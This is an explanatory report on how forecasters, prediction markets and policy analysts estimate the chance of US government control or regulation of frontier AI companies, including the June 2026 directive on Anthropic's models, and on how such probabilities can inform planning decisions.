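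Formal capability thresholds have the weakest record so far of moving governments. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber risk and still released it, with restrictions. No government is known to have proposed a law because of that rating. By contrast, a breach that Albanese called minor led him to propose a law within two months of hearing about it.

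## How likely do forecasters think government control of AI development is?

Forecasters have mostly estimated the chance that the US government will run the development of advanced AI or take over a company that does. Either would be a much larger step than the American interventions of 2026, none of which put officials in charge of training a model. The published probabilities range from 13 to 78 per cent, and much of that spread seems to come from differences in what forecasters counted as control.

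### A workshop of forecasters and policy experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced the most careful estimate at a three-hour online workshop, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

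The organisers used the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, a long-established way of collecting expert judgements over several rounds, but it does not push participants towards a consensus. The workshop went as follows:

1. A professional forecaster, Peter Wildeford, trained the participants in giving probabilities and ranges, and the organisers cleared up questions about the definitions.
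2. Each participant privately entered a forecast and the reasons for it.
3. The organisers revealed everybody's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, then showed data on past technologies. Participants could revise their numbers after each.
4. A facilitator from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, led a discussion of the disagreements.
5. Participants entered their final forecasts, and the organisers averaged them.

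The participants forecast who would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, which the report calls AIR-10. The definition covers research on better algorithms and new model designs, but not engineering large training runs or designing chips. In principle, somebody could test for it by randomly assigning research teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had produced them. If nobody runs such a test, a panel of experts would have to decide whether a system qualifies.

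The organisers chose this threshold because a tenfold speed-up could fit a decade of progress into a year. Some participants doubted that officials would notice companies passing it. One expected companies to pass it "without any government attention", because it is much less striking than, for example, a model that can help build a weapon.

### What counted as government-led

Under the report's strict definition, a project is government-led only if the government decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and also acquires the finished model so that it can decide how to use it.

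Two examples in the report show how much this definition excludes. In the first, the White House receives daily updates on a company's training run and the president can stop it, but he never does, and the company releases the model as planned. This is not a government-led project because the government did not acquire the model. In the second, the government plays no part in training, but a law requires the company to hand over a copy of any model with important military uses. This does not count because the government did not control the development. A project that combined both arrangements could count.

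By this standard, none of the laws and orders now in force in the United States or the EU amounts to government-led development, and even a strict licensing law would not qualify. The workshop's results therefore give little evidence about how likely ordinary regulation is, and a developer would be wrong to read a low number as a forecast of light regulation.

### How the 34 per cent breaks down

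Participants gave an average probability of 34 per cent that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40 per cent. The experts may have known something about Washington that the forecasters did not, but both groups were small. If one of the five experts answered 30 points higher than the other four, that answer would account for half the gap.

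The 34 per cent figure is conditional on AIR-10 first being built in the United States by the end of 2035. The overall chance of a government-led AIR-10 by then is 34 per cent multiplied by the probability of that condition. If that probability were 50 per cent, for example, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 0.34, or 17 per cent.

The average 90 per cent interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent. The organisers asked participants for a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the estimate of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather. The interval therefore shows how far participants thought better information and reasoning might move their own estimates. The organisers warn that the true uncertainty could be wider, because only two studies support the accuracy of the Delphi method over such long periods.

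Participants also divided their forecasts among five forms that a government-led project could take:

- a consortium, in which the government coordinates two or more laboratories (14 per cent)
- a single private contractor that signs up voluntarily (9 per cent)
- a government laboratory that does the whole project (4 per cent)
- nationalisation, in which a project starts at a private laboratory and finishes at a government one (4 per cent)
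- legal compulsion of a private company (3 per cent)

The five forms exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to the headline, and they do:

14 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 34.

Seven of the 11 participants gave five numbers that matched their own overall forecast exactly. Three were off by one percentage point and one by eight.

The consortium and the voluntary contractor account for about two-thirds of the total. Four participants thought the government would rather draw on the expertise of several companies than pick a winner. Nationalisation and compulsion together get only 7 points, but this probably understates the chance of nationalisation in the everyday sense. If the government took over a company before the company began its final project, the organisers would have counted that as a government laboratory. If it nationalised one laboratory and made it work with another, they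 would have counted that as a consortium.

Participants put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project at 46 per cent. The combined probability is

0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16,

or about 16 per cent, which leaves 18 per cent for civilian control, for instance by the Energy Department. Those who expected military control thought national security would be the main reason to start such a project at all. Against that, one participant pointed out that military control might exclude foreign nationals, who make up a large part of the leading laboratories' staff. The organisers later found that their historical data suggested a much higher figure for military or intelligence control, 77 per cent, but the participants had not seen it.

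On the main question, participants' most common argument in favour was competition with China. Against it, four thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Three expected officials to acquire such a system only after a company had built it. The 34 per cent excludes that outcome, although it would matter greatly to the company.

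The discussion changed the forecasts little. The first forecasts explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the final ones (R² = 0.9), and individual revisions were small on average, which rules out a large upward shift shared by everyone. Participants did not become more confident either, since the average width of their intervals went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. Three hours may have been too short, but participants had read each other's reasons by then, so the disagreement probably had more to do with different expectations of how the US government would behave than with facts that some of them lacked.

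### Why the choice of past cases matters

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how often similar events happen. The organisers gathered 35 American innovations, sorted them into five reference classes, and counted how many in each class came from government-led projects.

| Reference class | Government-led | Why advanced AI might belong in it |
|---|---|---|
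| Past AI developments | 23% | Private companies have built most leading models so far |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It will affect many industries |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It has both beneficial and harmful uses |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is difficult, and the payoff is uncertain |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | It may need vast sums of money |

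Advanced AI plausibly belongs in all five classes. Before considering anything about the present government, a forecaster would start from 23 per cent if they saw advanced AI as the next in a long line of AI models, or 78 per cent if they saw it as a megaproject. The organisers gave all five classes equal weight in a simple statistical model, which produced an estimate of 59 per cent, with an interval of 21 to 88 per cent.

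Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of this data, and megaprojects were the class they mentioned most. But they finished far below 59 per cent, so they evidently expected the government to play a smaller role than it had in the past. The figure for megaprojects does seem too high for AI. Governments led most megaprojects because few private companies could afford them, whereas AI companies are already paying for very expensive training runs. The figure for past AI developments may be too low, since few earlier models had much military value. For a system that arrives within a few years, past AI developments still look like the better starting point, because the government would have to catch up with companies that are well ahead of it in computing power and talent.

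The classes are also small. If the 35 cases were spread evenly, each class would have seven, and reclassifying one case would move that class's figure by 14 points. The organisers had to make many such choices. For example, they left out electricity and the Human Genome Project because people in several countries had developed them.

A separate base-rate study, which used cases collected by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, found a lower figure of 28 per cent. It counted 7.7 of 27.5 innovations made between 1880 and 2023 as government-controlled. The fractions come from shared inventions such as the digital computer, which counted as one-third government-controlled. "Control" meant that the government made at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment, whether or not it acquired the finished product.

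In the study, the government controlled 35 per cent of innovations made during the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19 per cent of those made in peacetime. A forecaster who expects a new cold war with China could therefore justify a higher starting estimate than one who expects peace, and the study uses 30 and 20 per cent as illustrations. The government also controlled 38 per cent of the most expensive innovations (three out of eight), compared with 24 per cent of the cheaper ones.

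The match between this 28 per cent and the workshop forecasters' 28 per cent is mostly a coincidence, so it does little to confirm their forecast. The two figures are based on different definitions of government control, and the base rate does not account for today's companies or politics. The two sets of historical cases also overlap, because both draw on the same book's account of general-purpose technologies, so they are not independent evidence.

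### Predictions of a government project

Some well-known writers have been far more confident than the workshop's participants. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. His definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence) is close to AIR-10. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, the US government enters a close partnership with the leading developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain, by 2027 and gains control over key decisions about training and deployment.

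By contrast, in 2025 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave only a 13 per cent chance that a "government project" would develop transformative AI. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* cites all three and notes that no earlier probabilities on the subject came from a structured method or from specialists in US government.

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* each describe a chain of events in which rapid progress alarms officials, who then step in. The weakest part of both accounts is the assumption that officials will have enough time to act. In the workshop, fast progress was a reason to expect less government leadership, because a company might finish before Washington had organised anything. *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem by having the government join an existing company instead of building its own laboratory. Such a partnership would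 meet the workshop's definition only if the government also acquired the model.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted a more gradual increase in government control in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They accept that national security will lead the US government to seek control over leading AI companies, but they think a full takeover is unlikely. Several of the laboratories belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, which have built their long-term plans around AI and would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. Officials also tend to believe that competition keeps America ahead. Most importantly, officials can get most of what they want by less drastic means. They might start by monitoring a company, then station officials inside it, restrict its customers, require a licence for large training runs or appoint members of its board, until it becomes hard to distinguish regulation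 from nationalisation.

The June 2026 directive fits this account better than it fits the idea of a single national project. Two years earlier, Cheng and Katzke had listed both customer restrictions that the Commerce Department used, first a ban on foreign users and then a list of approved organisations. But they deliberately gave no probabilities, and their account seems hard to disprove because almost any new rule could count as another step towards control.

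### What the prediction markets show

On Kalshi, a prediction market, people use real money to trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price gives a rough probability of the event. One contract pays out if the US government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 1 January 2030. Its price implied a 37 per cent chance on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), and 40 per cent on 7 June, five days before the directive, according to Octagon AI (2026).

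That number was based on only 419 traded contracts, worth about $168 at 40 cents each. In April the price fell by nine points and recovered two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move. Its own model also produced exactly 40 per cent, but such an exact match with the market is weak confirmation.

Metaculus asks nearly the same question with an earlier deadline, and its users compete for accuracy rather than money. In autumn 2025, 82 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20 per cent. By June 2026, the number of forecasters had risen to 111 and the forecast to 23 per cent.

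The extra year on Kalshi can hardly explain the difference between 23 and 40 per cent. If both numbers were right and meant the same thing, the chance of a takeover in 2029 alone, given none before then, would be

(0.40 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23) ≈ 0.22.

That is about as much risk in one year as in the previous two and a half years combined. The risk could rise that sharply, perhaps after a change of president in January 2029, but thin trading and different interpretations of "control" are more likely explanations for the increase.

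Manifold, which uses play money, has the most detailed criteria. In Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a company counts as having undergone "hard nationalization" if the federal government acquires a majority of its ownership and voting rights. It also counts if the government exercises comprehensive control, for example if most of these are true:

- all staff become federal employees with security clearances
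- the government appoints or approves executives
- the government owns and classifies all the company's research
- the government is the only legal distributor of its products

"Soft nationalization" requires at least two of three categories to be satisfied, and one condition is enough to satisfy a category. The management category includes permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority, two or more voting board seats for government appointees, and federal approval of executives. The operational category includes licences for large training runs, mandatory security clearances for some researchers, and government approval of any foreign customer. The financial category includes a federal stake of more than 25 per cent of voting shares, special shares with a veto, and a cap on investors' profits.

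In September 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 78 per cent chance of soft nationalisation of at least one frontier company by 2030, and a 47 per cent chance of hard nationalisation. For Anthropic alone, the figures were 50 and 25 per cent. The figure for soft nationalisation is high partly because the operational category is easy to satisfy. One of its conditions is government approval before deployment to government or military customers, which is close to ordinary procurement. A company that met this condition would need to meet only one more, from either of the other categories, to count as softly nationalised.

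But only nine people had traded on this question. That same month, traders on Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* gave just 23 per cent for a closely related event with a deadline a year earlier. Only two forecasters had answered the soft and hard questions in Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030*, and they gave similar answers of 75 and 40 per cent respectively.

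Two other Manifold questions are only about Anthropic. *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* defines control as "direct managerial authority", which must be dominant but need not be complete. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027* uses a looser definition that includes the power to override the company's leaders.

| Platform | Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast |
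|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 40% | 7 June 2026 |
| Metaculus | Control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 23% | June 2026 |
| Manifold | Soft nationalisation of any frontier company | By 1 January 2030 | 78% | September 2025 |
| Manifold | Hard nationalisation of any frontier company | By 1 January 2030 | 47% | September 2025 |
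| Manifold | Nationalisation of a major AI laboratory | Before 2029 | 23% | September 2025 |
| Manifold | Control of Anthropic or its major technologies | Before 2030 | 23% | September 2025 |
| Manifold | Functional control of Anthropic | End of 2027 | 14% | April 2026 |

The workshop's participants considered a contract with a company the second most likely form of government leadership, but such a contract may not count in other forecasts. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* excludes relationships like the one between the government and its military contractors. If a company built AIR-10 under a defence contract, and the government decided when to start and stop and took the finished model, the workshop would count that as government leadership, but the Manifold market probably wouldn't count it as nationalization.

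### The June directive under two sets of criteria

The directive of 12 June 2026 shows how much a forecast's outcome depends on its resolution criteria, the written conditions for counting the forecast event as having happened. Seven months earlier, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, had opened a question that seems to describe the directive closely. *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls "explicitly targeting frontier AI model development" that took effect between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026.

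The directive was a legally enforceable export control on two frontier models, and it took effect within those dates. But it doesn't meet the criteria, because they also require a control to "apply broadly and not be limited to a single country or entity". The directive covered foreign users everywhere, but it was a letter to one company.

It may fail a second condition, which required a control to cover model weights, computing resources for training, or cloud access for developing or training frontier models. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter appeared to treat the model itself as the controlled item, instead of its weights. Most of the customers who lost access were using a finished model, not training one.

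A forecaster who correctly predicted in November 2025 that the administration would use export controls against a frontier model by July would therefore lose on this question, unless some other measure qualified. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could have used another legal form, publishing a control in a holding category of its export list with technical thresholds that applied to every developer. Such a control would probably have counted if it had been published in June and covered model weights, even if only Anthropic's two models had exceeded the thresholds.

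Manifold's question about functional control of Anthropic leads to nearly the opposite answer. Its criteria include the power to override the board and executives on "core business decisions, development, or deployment of AI models". Anthropic's leaders wanted to keep Fable 5 on sale, and the government made them withdraw it, which was clearly a decision about deployment. On a literal reading, the criteria were met in June, after traders gave that outcome a 14 per cent chance in April.

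The person judging the question could reasonably disagree. The examples in the criteria include nationalisation and a court-ordered receivership, which are far more drastic than an order about two products. Anthropic also kept selling its other models and training new ones. Regulators can force a carmaker to recall a car without controlling the company. But the criteria explicitly mention deployment, so either answer is defensible, and traders in April could not have known which interpretation would apply.

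The directive goes halfway towards meeting Manifold's criteria for soft nationalisation. Officials required a licence for any foreign user of the two models, which arguably satisfies the condition about foreign customers and therefore the operational category. The directive does not satisfy the management or financial category. It falls well short of the workshop's definition, because the government neither controlled the models' development nor acquired them. It probably doesn't count as "operational control" under Kalshi's terms either, because Anthropic's managers kept running the company.

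### Forecasts of milder measures

Fewer people have published forecasts of the measures that developers are more likely to face, such as licensing or mandatory testing. Manifold's criteria for soft nationalisation include a federal licence for large training runs, but a licence is only one of many ways to satisfy the operational category, so readers cannot infer from the 78 per cent how likely traders thought licensing was.

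The forecast closest to licensing is Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), which concerns a veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. In August 2025, 72 forecasters put the chance at 10 per cent. An earlier group of 18 on Metaculus had given the same figure, with a range of 8 to 15 per cent. The June directive worked much like a veto on two models, but "formal" suggests a standing power over releases in general. The president had expressly declined to create such a power in an executive order signed ten days before the directive. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's draft bill would count as a formal veto, because officials would need a judge's approval.

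Ten per cent now looks somewhat low, because the forecasts came before the interventions of 2026 and before Anthropic and OpenAI began asking Congress for binding rules. But a much higher number would be hard to justify, because a statute would still have to survive a likely presidential veto before the end of 2027.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a 1 per cent chance of a broader event, a federal law that substantively regulates AI or authorises its regulation. The deadline, in December 2025, was then only 26 days away, so the forecast is almost no guide to later years. Forecasters have given restrictions higher probabilities over much longer periods. In June 2026, Metaculus showed about a 40 per cent chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050, and a 9 per cent chance of an agreement with China to limit frontier AI development before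 2029.

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimated the chance that a frontier developer other than Anthropic would receive an order comparable to the June directive, which restricted access to a model already in use. It gave 12 per cent by the end of 2026, 20 per cent by the middle of 2027 and 30 per cent by the end of 2027. Using a real event as the standard makes the question less ambiguous, although people can still disagree about what is comparable. OpenAI's staggered launch of GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably not qualify, because the government made a request rather than issuing an order, and the public did not have the model yet.

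FutureSearch describes the risk in 2026 as suppressed, because other developers had cooperated with the government and officials had signalled that they were unlikely to extend the controls. But its forecasts suggest a fairly steady risk. They give a 12 per cent chance of an order in the rest of 2026. If none came by the end of the year, the chance of one in the next six months would be (0.20 − 0.12) / 0.88, or about 9 per cent. If there was still no order by then, the chance in the following six months would be (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 12.5 per cent.

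The risk to other developers depends largely on why the government acted in June. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) puts 52 per cent on political leverage against Anthropic, 30 per cent on a real fear of foreign access, 10 per cent on a sincere mistake, and 8 per cent on a belief that the model was dangerous in anyone's hands. If the main reason was political, a developer on good terms with the White House has less to fear, at least while those good terms last. If it was foreign access, any company that sells an equally capable model abroad could face similar action, however well it gets on with officials. A bill on remote access, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22, would give the government firmer legal authority to act if it became law.

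## How can probability forecasts of intervention be used in policy planning?

British and American intelligence agencies have assigned probabilities to political events for years, so there is some evidence of how officials use them. The American agencies built accurate forecasting systems but hardly used them and then let them close.

### What governments have done with forecasts

The simplest official tool is a shared vocabulary for probability. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed one in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story, and UK intelligence analysts now use an updated version. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out seven probability bands, each with its own phrase. "Highly unlikely" means roughly 10 to 20 per cent, "unlikely" 25 to 35, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50, and "likely or probable" 55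 to 75. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their evidence, their methods and how fast the situation is changing.

On this yardstick, the workshop's 34 per cent chance of a government-led AI project counts as "unlikely". A minister who hears that word might do nothing, although a one-in-three chance can justify some preparation. The workshop's interval of 11 to 61 per cent spans four of the yardstick's seven bands, so an analyst would presumably give the estimate a low confidence rating. A prediction market can't provide such a rating. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains that nobody can tell whether a trader is acting on inside information or on social media sentiment.

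In April 2020 the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting tournament. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, or how far covid rates would fall. It reports that within about a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and some other bodies had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* reports that the platform has since ended, although its work may resume at the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

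From 2010, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, in which staff traded for points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. These were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market, and its funding ran out in 2020.

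IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, also held a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to the forecasters with the best records, whom it called superforecasters. Its forecasts were more accurate than the prediction market's. However, none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use such forecasts in a finished report.

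The 25 interviewees had all worked in national security and knew these programmes. Sixty per cent gave bureaucratic politics as a reason for the neglect of the forecasts, for instance because crowd forecasts threaten analysts who have built careers on their expertise. Fifty-six per cent thought decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and 48 per cent thought people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent blamed difficulty of use. The group was small and had an interest in forecasting, but its answers suggest that a better website would not have helped much.

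The National Intelligence Council, which advises the director of national intelligence, announced another pilot of a forecasting platform. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, was hopeful about the pilot and cited Cosmic Bazaar as proof that such a platform could succeed inside a government.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative came closest of any programme to forecasting AI intervention. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University and became INFER at the University of Maryland before RAND took it over. INFER (2023) announced that it would compare its forecasts with Cosmic Bazaar's on the same science and technology questions. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, RAND took topic requests from its own researchers and from policymakers they supported. The platform's questions included some on new AI laws and export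 controls. In May 2025, RAND wanted the initiative to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). It has since closed, leaving an archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people.

No public record shows a government preparing, timing or dropping an intervention against an AI developer because of a numerical forecast. Some governments may have done so in secret, but the history of the American prediction market makes that seem unlikely.

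### A rule for deciding when to prepare

Suppose the US Energy Department is deciding whether to prepare for a government-led AI project by vetting staff and securing a site. All the costs and savings that follow are invented. Preparing costs $10 million and saves $40 million if the project goes ahead, because doing the same work in a hurry would cost far more. If p is the probability of the project, preparing pays on average when

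p × 40 > 10, or p > 0.25.

At 34 per cent, preparing gains 0.34 × 40 − 10 = $3.6 million on average, so the department should go ahead. At 11 per cent it would lose $5.6 million, and at 61 per cent it would gain $14.4 million, so the workshop's interval includes both probabilities at which preparing is worthwhile and probabilities at which it isn't. A department that must choose today between full preparation and nothing should still go by its best single estimate. The interval becomes important if the department can find out more first or start with smaller preparations.

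The 34 per cent figure is also conditional on someone in the United States building the AI system in question by the end of 2035. If there is only an even chance of that, the figure falls to 17 per cent, and preparation is not justified under the rule.

The department can estimate the value of further research by taking the 34 per cent at face value and assuming that research would move it to either 61 or 11 per cent. The chances of these results must be 46 and 54 per cent for the average to remain 34. The department would then prepare only if the estimate rose, for an average gain of 0.46 × $14.4 million = $6.6 million. Preparing at once gains $3.6 million, so the research is worth up to $3 million. This figure is generous because research would seldom move an estimate so far, and because it assumes that the delay costs nothing. If a late start cut the saving from $40 million to $30 million,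 the research would be worth only about $0.2 million.

A cheap, reversible step is often better than either choice. Suppose the department can spend $2 million now on plans and a shortlist of sites, and the other $8 million only if it sees a warning sign, such as a funding request to Congress. Assume the sign appears in time in 80 per cent of cases where a project is coming, and in 20 per cent of cases where it isn't. The table gives the average gain in millions of dollars compared with doing nothing.

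| Probability of a project | Prepare fully now | Start small, finish on a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | −5.6 | −0.6 |
| 17% | −3.2 | +1.0 |
| 34% | +3.6 | +5.6 |
| 61% | +14.4 | +13.0 |

With these numbers, doing nothing is best if the probability is below about 13 per cent, and full preparation is best if it is above 50 per cent. Starting small is best in between, where most of the workshop's interval lies, so the department can have a good idea of what to do even if it is very unsure of the probability.

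Starting small works only if the warning leaves time to act. Anthropic says that in June it got 90 minutes' notice of the government's demand to take its models down. If the sign appeared in time in only 40 per cent of cases, starting small would gain $1.3 million at a forecast of 34 per cent, much less than preparing fully. A company that fears a sudden order should therefore finish more of its preparations beforehand than one that fears a new statute.

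### Forecasts that depend on a trigger

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens. An official might ask how likely a mandatory rule is within six months if a developer reports that a model has crossed a certain cyber threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance of such a report in the coming year. A rule follows within six months in half of those cases, and there is a 10 per cent chance of one over the same period without a report. The overall probability is

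0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

This is below the 25 per cent at which full preparation becomes worthwhile in the earlier example, so a planner with the same costs would hold off. If the report came, the probability would rise to 50 per cent and preparation would clearly be worthwhile. The planner can write a response plan in advance that states what counts as a report, who starts work that day, how much they may spend and when they can stop. Colleagues can then debate the threshold calmly beforehand instead of on the day a model crosses it.

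Planners still need to find suitable triggers. Foretell started with three scenarios for the AI industry and for tensions between the United States and China, and broke them down into short-term questions that forecasters could answer, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). Ingber reports that the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung holds workshops where European officials discuss a strategic problem and pick indicators to watch, which later become questions on the foundation's forecasting site.

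At least one workshop has attempted conditional forecasts of AI policy. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held it over two days in 2023. Participants thought meaningful US policy action before 2027 was unlikely, but more likely if an AI incident happened first. They put the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at either 51 or 68 per cent, depending on hardware policy. Only five or six people answered the average question, and Metaculus warned that the results had "low to moderate resilience".

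A response plan that took effect only after an accident would have covered Australia's proposed law but not the American order and export controls of June.

The wording of a forecast question can determine whether an event counts as intervention. OpenAI confirmed its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, so a six-month window starting then would close on 1 March 2027. Australia announced its plan for mandatory duties within that window, but the plan was a response to a breach and isn't binding yet. It would count only if the question included proposals as well as rules in force.

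A conditional forecast doesn't show that the trigger causes the rule. A company that only wants to know when to prepare can ignore this, but it matters to an official choosing where to set a threshold, because officials elsewhere may have been reacting to something else that happened at the same time. If nobody ever crosses the threshold, the forecast can't be scored.

### The case for keeping options open

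A government could make its plans depend less on forecasts rather than trying to improve them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the capacity to regulate well later. They claim that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years. If all four claims are right, a government that waits for certainty will start building that capacity too late, and any detailed rules it writes today will probably be wrong.

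Their example of a rule that would have quickly become outdated is SB 1047, a California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the threshold would still have looked dated. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change it, whereas an agency with the power to update the definition could have acted much sooner.

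Most of Winter and Bullock's recommendations concern information and people. They want reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, more testing, better security for model weights and much more hiring of experts. They also favour rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, and they want Congress not to override state laws until it has federal rules to replace them. They compare the abandoned Biden reporting rule to about five companies each sending an email every few months, but the commerce department estimated that it would take 5,000 hours a year.

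They argue that such measures are worth paying for even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money is wasted. This is the same planning rule with much larger savings. If preparing costs 10 and there is a 5 per cent chance that it will be needed, it is worthwhile only if it would then save more than 200. But a big enough saving justifies almost any measure, so a government can't use this argument to choose between them. That would not matter if money were the only limit, but governments are also short of skilled staff, and an expert who spends the year reading routine reports has no time to build a test.

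Winter and Bullock answer four objections:

- **Officials may use new powers too readily.** They reply that most of their measures only gather information, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies.
- **Flexible agencies weaken democratic control.** They accept the tension, but think an unprepared government is more likely to resort to undemocratic emergency measures.
- **A government could use its new capacity against its opponents.** They take this seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers off their list, and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.
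- **Private regulators could do the job.** They reply that somebody has to supervise those regulators and compel companies that refuse to take part.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic has complained to investors that regulators use its disclosures against it. The answer to the third objection is more convincing, especially since the export controls on Anthropic came two months after the essay.

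Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, accepts that this approach will seem too cautious to anyone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm. One reader replied that a Supreme Court decision of 29 June had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which would make it hard to build an expert staff there. Another thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the option. That seems right, since a government that keeps its options open without writing down any triggers will still have to argue about when to act.

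### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. A 34 per cent forecast scores 0.34² ≈ 0.12 if the event doesn't happen and 0.66² ≈ 0.44 if it does. A perfectly sensible 34 per cent forecast will therefore look worse than a coin toss about one time in three, so a single result is no basis for judging it.

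A few results provide little evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 34 per cent probability to each of five possible interventions and another gives 20 per cent. If one of the five happens, the second forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.16 against 0.18 (lower is better). If two happen, the ranking reverses, and the first forecaster scores 0.24 against 0.28.

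Results from forecasting tournaments, which ask hundreds of questions, support the use of forecasts of up to about a year. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* cites good evidence that superforecasters beat subject experts over that period, but only limited evidence that they stay accurate for longer. Even the one-year record may overstate how useful their forecasts are for policy. According to *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a new programme, IARPA picked questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of policy relevance. The proposal suggests that forecasters estimate the effects of interventions under consideration, although these estimates are harder to score.

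Expert panels also have a poor record of forecasting the technology itself. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Such errors can affect forecasts of government action, though they don't show that those forecasts are too low. In the earlier conditional example, if the true chance of a model crossing the threshold were 60 per cent instead of 30, the overall probability of a rule would rise from 22 to 34 per cent, and the planner should already have been preparing.

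Few forecasts about AI policy have been scored, and some of the best scores are for easy questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* records that Congress passed no law regulating AI in 2025, so the crowd's final forecast of 1 per cent earned an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001. The crowd had put the chance at only about 4 per cent in May. Executive orders didn't count, so the same question about 2026 would have excluded the June order.

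In *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), Metaculus asked whether a president would revoke or materially amend Biden's AI order before November 2028. Thirty forecasters put the chance at 88.5 per cent. Trump revoked the order, which gives the forecast a Brier score of about 0.01, where 0 is perfect. That is a good result on a clear question, but the forecasters may have settled on the number after Trump won the election, when the revocation was easier to predict.

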